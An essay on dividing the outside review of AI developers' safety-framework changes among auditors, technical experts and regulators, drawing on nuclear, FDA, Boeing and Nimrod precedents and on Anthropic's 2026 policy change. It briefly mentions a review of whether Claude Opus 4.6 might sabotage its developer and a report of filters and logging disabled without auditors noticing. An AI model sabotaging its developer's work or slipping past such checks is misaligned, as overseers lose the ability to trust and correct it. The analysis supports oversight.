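Judges defer to directors partly because the losses from a bad decision fall on shareholders, who chose the directors and can sell their shares or spread their money over many companies if they dislike the risk. Directors also have their own shares and reputations at stake, so they have more reason to avoid mistakes than a judge, who loses nothing if the decision is wrong.

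This argument is a good one for much of a safety framework. If a board decides that a slower testing schedule is worth the lost sales, the company bears the cost and others have little reason to interfere. The argument is much weaker when the board accepts more danger.

Suppose loosening a safeguard is worth $20 billion to a company valued at $1.5 trillion, but adds a 0.5% chance of a disaster that would wipe the company out and do $15 trillion of damage to everyone else. (Apart from the valuation, these figures are invented.) The shareholders' expected loss from the disaster is $7.5 billion, so their expected net gain is $12.5 billion. Everyone else's expected loss is $75 billion. An honest, well-informed board that cared only about its shareholders would approve the change.

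The company would reply that the public also benefits, for example from better medicines or stronger defenses against hackers, and that a public benefit corporation has to count the harm to outsiders as well. Both points are fair. If the early release were worth more than $62.5 billion to the public, the change would be good for the world overall. But the board would be estimating that benefit itself while its shareholders had $12.5 billion at stake. Outsiders also cannot protect themselves from a pandemic the way investors can protect themselves from a loss, by selling their shares.

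Directors may lose less than the argument suggests. Boeing's directors paid none of the $237.5 million settlement, and a director who sits on several boards can withstand the failure of one company. Anthropic's trustees have no shares to lose. That makes them more credible when they approve a risky change, but they can hardly claim deference on the grounds that they would lose by being wrong.

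## Dividing the review among several bodies

A reviewer has much more reason to defer to a board on how long a round of tests should take than on how much danger other people should accept. The same justification can include both decisions, so a reviewer who applies a single level of deference will probably defer too much on the danger or too little on the tests.

Suppose a developer relaxes its biological-weapons threshold and publishes this (invented) justification:

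- "Our safety committee approved the change after reading the results of a laboratory trial."
- "The trial showed that the model gives novices no meaningful help."
- "Competitors will release equally capable models within six months."
- "The remaining risk is acceptable."

A reviewer who applied the deference of *Baltimore Gas* to every statement might accept the whole justification, including the statement about the committee, which anyone with the minutes could check. If the reviewer instead demanded proof of everything, the statement about competitors would be rejected, because nobody can prove what competitors will do.

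### Matching strictness to the claim

The alternative is to set the strictness separately for each kind of claim.

The developer should get almost no deference on whether it followed its own procedure. Whether the committee read the results before it voted, for example, is a question of fact, and the developer's expertise in biology doesn't make its account of the meeting more reliable.

An expert with access to the data needs to review the claim about the trial. The expert only has to check whether a competent specialist could interpret the results as the developer does, and whether the developer left out any contrary results. The expert doesn't have to agree with the developer, since specialists often interpret the same results differently.

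A reviewer can insist that the developer say how sure it is of its forecast about competitors. "Will release within six months" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance, and the change might make sense only at the higher figure. The developer should also say what the forecast is based on and what would show that it was wrong.

The developer's technical knowledge gives a reviewer no reason to defer to it on whether the risk is acceptable. A reviewer in California probably could not impose a different threshold, but it could ask the developer to state plainly what risk it is accepting and in exchange for what, so that the public can debate it.

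### When facts and values come mixed

This approach assumes that a reviewer can tell the kinds of claim apart. In *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government* (1983), Yellin argued that nobody can do this for hard environmental questions. He was answering people who wanted "science courts", panels of experts that would settle the facts of a dispute and leave the policy to officials. They argued that unless somebody enforces the boundary between fact and policy, experts will gradually take over decisions that belong to elected governments. Yellin thought this argument had force, and he accepted that some questions are purely technical, such as how a pollutant spreads through the air under agreed assumptions. But he wrote that the disputes that reach agencies and courts often depend on evidence too weak to settle them.

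His example is whether workers who breathe benzene, an industrial chemical, at ten parts per million for years are twice as likely to get leukemia. Scientists could not settle this from the evidence alone, because they did not know how leukemia starts and had no precise figures for exposures that low. Anyone who answered the question had to decide how much evidence was enough, which depends partly on whether it is worse to miss a real danger or to restrict a harmless exposure.

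The same thing happens in a biology test. Suppose 20 novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help. Without it, 10% would succeed, and the developer would consider the model dangerous if its help raised the true success rate to 30%. The developer has to decide how many successes out of 20 should count as a warning.

| Rule for calling the model dangerous | Chance of flagging a harmless model | Chance of clearing a dangerous one |
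|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 20 succeed | 32% | 4% |
| At least 5 of 20 succeed | 4% | 24% |

If four novices succeed, the model is dangerous under the three-success rule and safe under the five-success rule. A statistician can calculate every number in the table but can't say which rule to use, because that depends on how bad each mistake would be. Readers wouldn't see that choice in the developer's sentence that the trial "showed no meaningful help".

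The best reply is that a reviewer doesn't need to sort every sentence into facts and values. The expert can report how often each rule would lead to each mistake, and the developer can be required to say which rule it chose and why. A judge or regulator with no training in biology can follow that explanation. Yellin, too, rejected the conclusion that mixed questions put science out of reach, calling it "a celebration of ignorance". He wanted institutions that would mix technical and political roles in a controlled way.

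This reply works only if somebody notices the choice, and the person who notices will usually be the expert. Whoever appoints the expert should therefore ask for a list of the judgment calls in the test as well as an opinion on the result.

### How three older regimes divided the work

In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed plans for an experimental reactor near Detroit. It wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that there was not yet enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, approved construction anyway and kept the letter from the public. After one of the commissioners told Congress about the letter, Congress established the panel by law in 1957, told it to review applications for power reactors and required its reports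 to be public. Labor unions challenged the Detroit reactor's permit in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

Congress left the decision with the commission and changed only what outsiders could see. Yellin credits the commission with scientific and engineering skills "of the highest order", but says that its committed specialists worked in a process closed to effective review by outsiders. Investigations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that regulators had neglected areas such as operator training and quality control. For AI, the 1956 letter suggests that expert advice is much more useful if the developer can't hide it. A law could require a developer to publish any expert objection to a changed framework alongside its own reasons, with dangerous details removed.

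**New drugs.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists about difficult applications, then decides for itself. Daval and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2023) found that the FDA's decisions matched 88% of committee votes from 2010 to 2021. The agency approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported but turned down only 67% of those they opposed. These figures don't show how much influence the committees had, since the FDA and its advisers saw the same evidence and might have agreed anyway.

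The best-known disagreement was over aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the evidence showed that the drug worked. On the main question, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The following June, the agency approved the drug by another route, reasoning that it was reasonably likely to help patients because it cleared plaques from the brain. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on that argument, and three members resigned.

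Experts can only help with the question they are asked. A developer might ask virologists whether its model helps novices, get an unwelcome answer, and then defend a looser safety threshold by arguing that rivals are about to release similar models. The experts should see the final justification before the developer publishes it, and be free to say that it relies on a claim they didn't examine.

About 1,500 Boeing employees did aircraft certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff. This largely closed the expertise gap, because the people checking the 737 MAX understood it very well, but it did much less to reduce Boeing's informational advantage over the FAA.

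The plane had new software that could push its nose down. In the early design, the software acted only in rare high-speed maneuvers and moved the tail slightly. In 2016 Boeing made it about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds, where a single faulty sensor could set it off. Key FAA officials who had considered the milder version did not learn of the change. The software contributed to both crashes, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about it. Pressure may also have been a problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this kind of work said they felt undue pressure.

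An AI developer changes its models and safeguards far more often than Boeing changes a plane. An evaluator's approval should therefore name the version it covers, and when that version changes, the developer should have to tell everyone who relied on the approval.

### A safety case as the shared record

In all three examples, somebody who needed to know something was left out. A shared document could make that less likely, and other industries already have a suitable one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide it into four parts:

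- an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million
- an argument that the system meets the objective
- the evidence for each step of the argument
- the conditions under which the argument holds

The reader of a safety case is supposed to assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its safety framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, including why the thresholds are where they are. A safety case normally covers one system rather than a company's whole policy, but this requirement makes it useful when the policy changes. A developer that moved a threshold would have to rewrite every part of the argument that depended on the old one, and a reviewer could see which claims were no longer supported.

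The developer would write the safety case, since it knows the model best. An auditor could check the parts of the argument about procedure, and technical evaluators could check the tests. A board or regulator would then read the whole argument and decide. Buhl and colleagues note that in some industries the regulator both checks the case and decides.

Anthropic already does something similar. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue that the danger from misaligned models is low. One of them is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. The report's limitations section acknowledges that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets the company split an outside review among several reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one of them reviews each section.

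METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's agents, has reviewed parts of several such documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. It found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but that the reasoning was weak in several places. Someone who checked only the evidence would have missed those weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section in the February Risk Report because it expected Anthropic to revise that section. It explained how the versions differed, which is the kind of record the FAA needed when Boeing's software changed.

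In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A numbered argument makes such partial disagreement easy to express. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings.

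The known weakness of safety cases is confirmation bias, because an author who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently finished a safety case in which it should have identified the danger.

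Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the Nimrod Review (2009). Most of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE had left over 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

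Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance. They say there is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, though most practitioners think it does. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and call them "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger. A developer could go further by paying a separate team to write the strongest case against a change and giving reviewers both documents. Anthropic's August report includes a review of its argument by Claude. Such a review costs little and may catch mistakes. But it is weak evidence by itself, because the argument is about whether models like Claude can be trusted.

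### Anthropic's reasons, one at a time

No outside body appears to have formally reviewed Anthropic's reasons for replacing its policy in February 2026. A review divided among several bodies might start with four statements from the company's justification.

Anthropic said in its February post that it had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is a claim about what Anthropic did, so an auditor could test it without deferring to the company.

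The test would have been harder than it sounds. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to those platforms. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so an auditor who sampled the logs would have found nothing wrong. The auditor would have needed to list every way people could reach the models and test each one. The February post did not mention this exception, and whoever wrote it may not have known about it.

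**Tests cannot show whether models have crossed the thresholds.** This claim is an interpretation of evidence, and it applied to more than biology. On February 10, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic wrote that ruling out another threshold, AI R&D-4, was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. A model would cross that threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 removed the threshold, along with a promise to make an affirmative case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from any model that crossed it.

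Evaluators with the full test results could say whether a competent specialist would find them inconclusive. A government institute would probably be best at judging the biology tests, and a group like METR the AI research tests. Someone would then have to ask why inconclusive tests are a reason to loosen the policy, since the old one required Anthropic to assume the worst when it couldn't rule a danger out. Anthropic answers that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading governments and rivals to act. That explains why the thresholds failed to produce joint action, but it is less clear how it bears on the precautions Anthropic takes itself.

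**One company cannot achieve the highest safeguards alone.** Security specialists could check this if Anthropic gave them its plans and cost estimates for each level of protection. The claim also contains a value judgment, because a safeguard may be possible but cost more than the company wants to pay. A reviewer taking a hard look would ask about alternatives too. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, a commitment that doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

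The claim that rivals would carry on if Anthropic paused, making the world less safe, is mostly a prediction, so the reviewer needs to know how confident the company is in it. Suppose a pause would do 10 units of good if rivals slowed down too, and 5 units of harm if they didn't. Pausing is then better on average whenever the chance that rivals slow down is above one in three. If there is a 60% chance that they carry on, Anthropic is right that they probably would, but pausing is still the better choice.

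The units are invented, and the real quantities would be very hard to estimate, but the company could give its rough probabilities and state its assumptions about the good and the harm. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires part of this in future. If the company thinks the danger from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors. The same comparison for the February change would give a reviewer something to test.

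| Anthropic's statement | Kind of claim | Reviewer best placed to test it | Evidence needed | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 safeguards are in place | What the company did | Independent auditor | A list of every route to the models, and a test of each | No deference |
| Tests cannot settle whether models crossed thresholds | Reading of evidence | Government institute for biology; a group like METR for AI research | Full test results, including discarded ones, and data from the laboratory trial | Accept if a competent specialist could read the results that way |
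| One company cannot achieve the highest safeguards alone | Technical claim, with a judgment about cost | Security specialists advising a regulator | Plans, cost estimates and the alternatives considered | Expert check on feasibility; no deference on what cost is reasonable |
| Rivals would carry on, and the world would be less safe | Prediction, with a judgment about acceptable risk | An institute that tests several companies, for rivals' safeguards; a public authority such as the EU's AI Office, for the risk | Probabilities, assumptions and a comparison with rivals | Stated uncertainty for the forecast; no technical deference on the risk |

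The public evidence is enough to qualify the statement about ASL-3 safeguards but not to settle the other statements. A reviewer with only that evidence could ask Anthropic for more, but could not fairly call the whole change right or wrong.

Anthropic would find it hard to object to outside review in principle. Version 3.0 says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

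### What several reviewers cost

The most obvious drawback of dividing the review is delay. METR published its November review 113 days after the cutoff date for the model information in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic's policy is to ask outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. Four reviewers working one after another at that pace would take 120 days. They could all start at once, but whoever judges how much risk is acceptable needs the technical experts' findings first, so two stages totaling 60 days seem more realistic.

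Not every change deserves that much attention. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to cut its reactor safeguards panel to the legal minimum and have the panel focus its licensing reviews on truly novel or noteworthy issues. The order may go too far for reactors, but sorting changes by importance makes sense for safety frameworks. One reviewer might be enough for a corrected definition, while ending a pledge to pause might require all of them. The developer shouldn't sort the changes alone, because it would be tempted to call them minor.

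Reviewers will also disagree, and the rule for combining their answers strongly affects which changes pass. Suppose four reviewers work independently, and each wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes and wrongly accepts 30% of unsound ones. If a change needs all four approvals, 34% of sound changes will fail. If the developer needs only one approval and can choose whose to use, 76% of unsound changes will pass. A divided review is closer to needing all four, since each reviewer covers a different part of the argument. Its mistakes would therefore mostly delay sound changes, which is tolerable if a rejection only requires the developer to explain itself better.

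The least obvious drawback is that each reviewer may rely on a check that another reviewer never made, as happened with the Nimrod. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not. The trustees may have thought that others were looking at it, but METR's review covered only the section on automated research.

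Reviewers can reduce this problem by listing what they verified themselves and what they took from someone else. It would also help to have a second reviewer check a few randomly chosen claims, because a divided review otherwise checks each claim only once. Some claims may get no check at all, particularly the steps that connect one reviewer's part of the argument to another's. An auditor could confirm that the committee met, and a virologist could confirm the trial results, without either asking whether those results justified the new threshold. One body therefore has to read the whole argument, even if it takes most technical findings from others.
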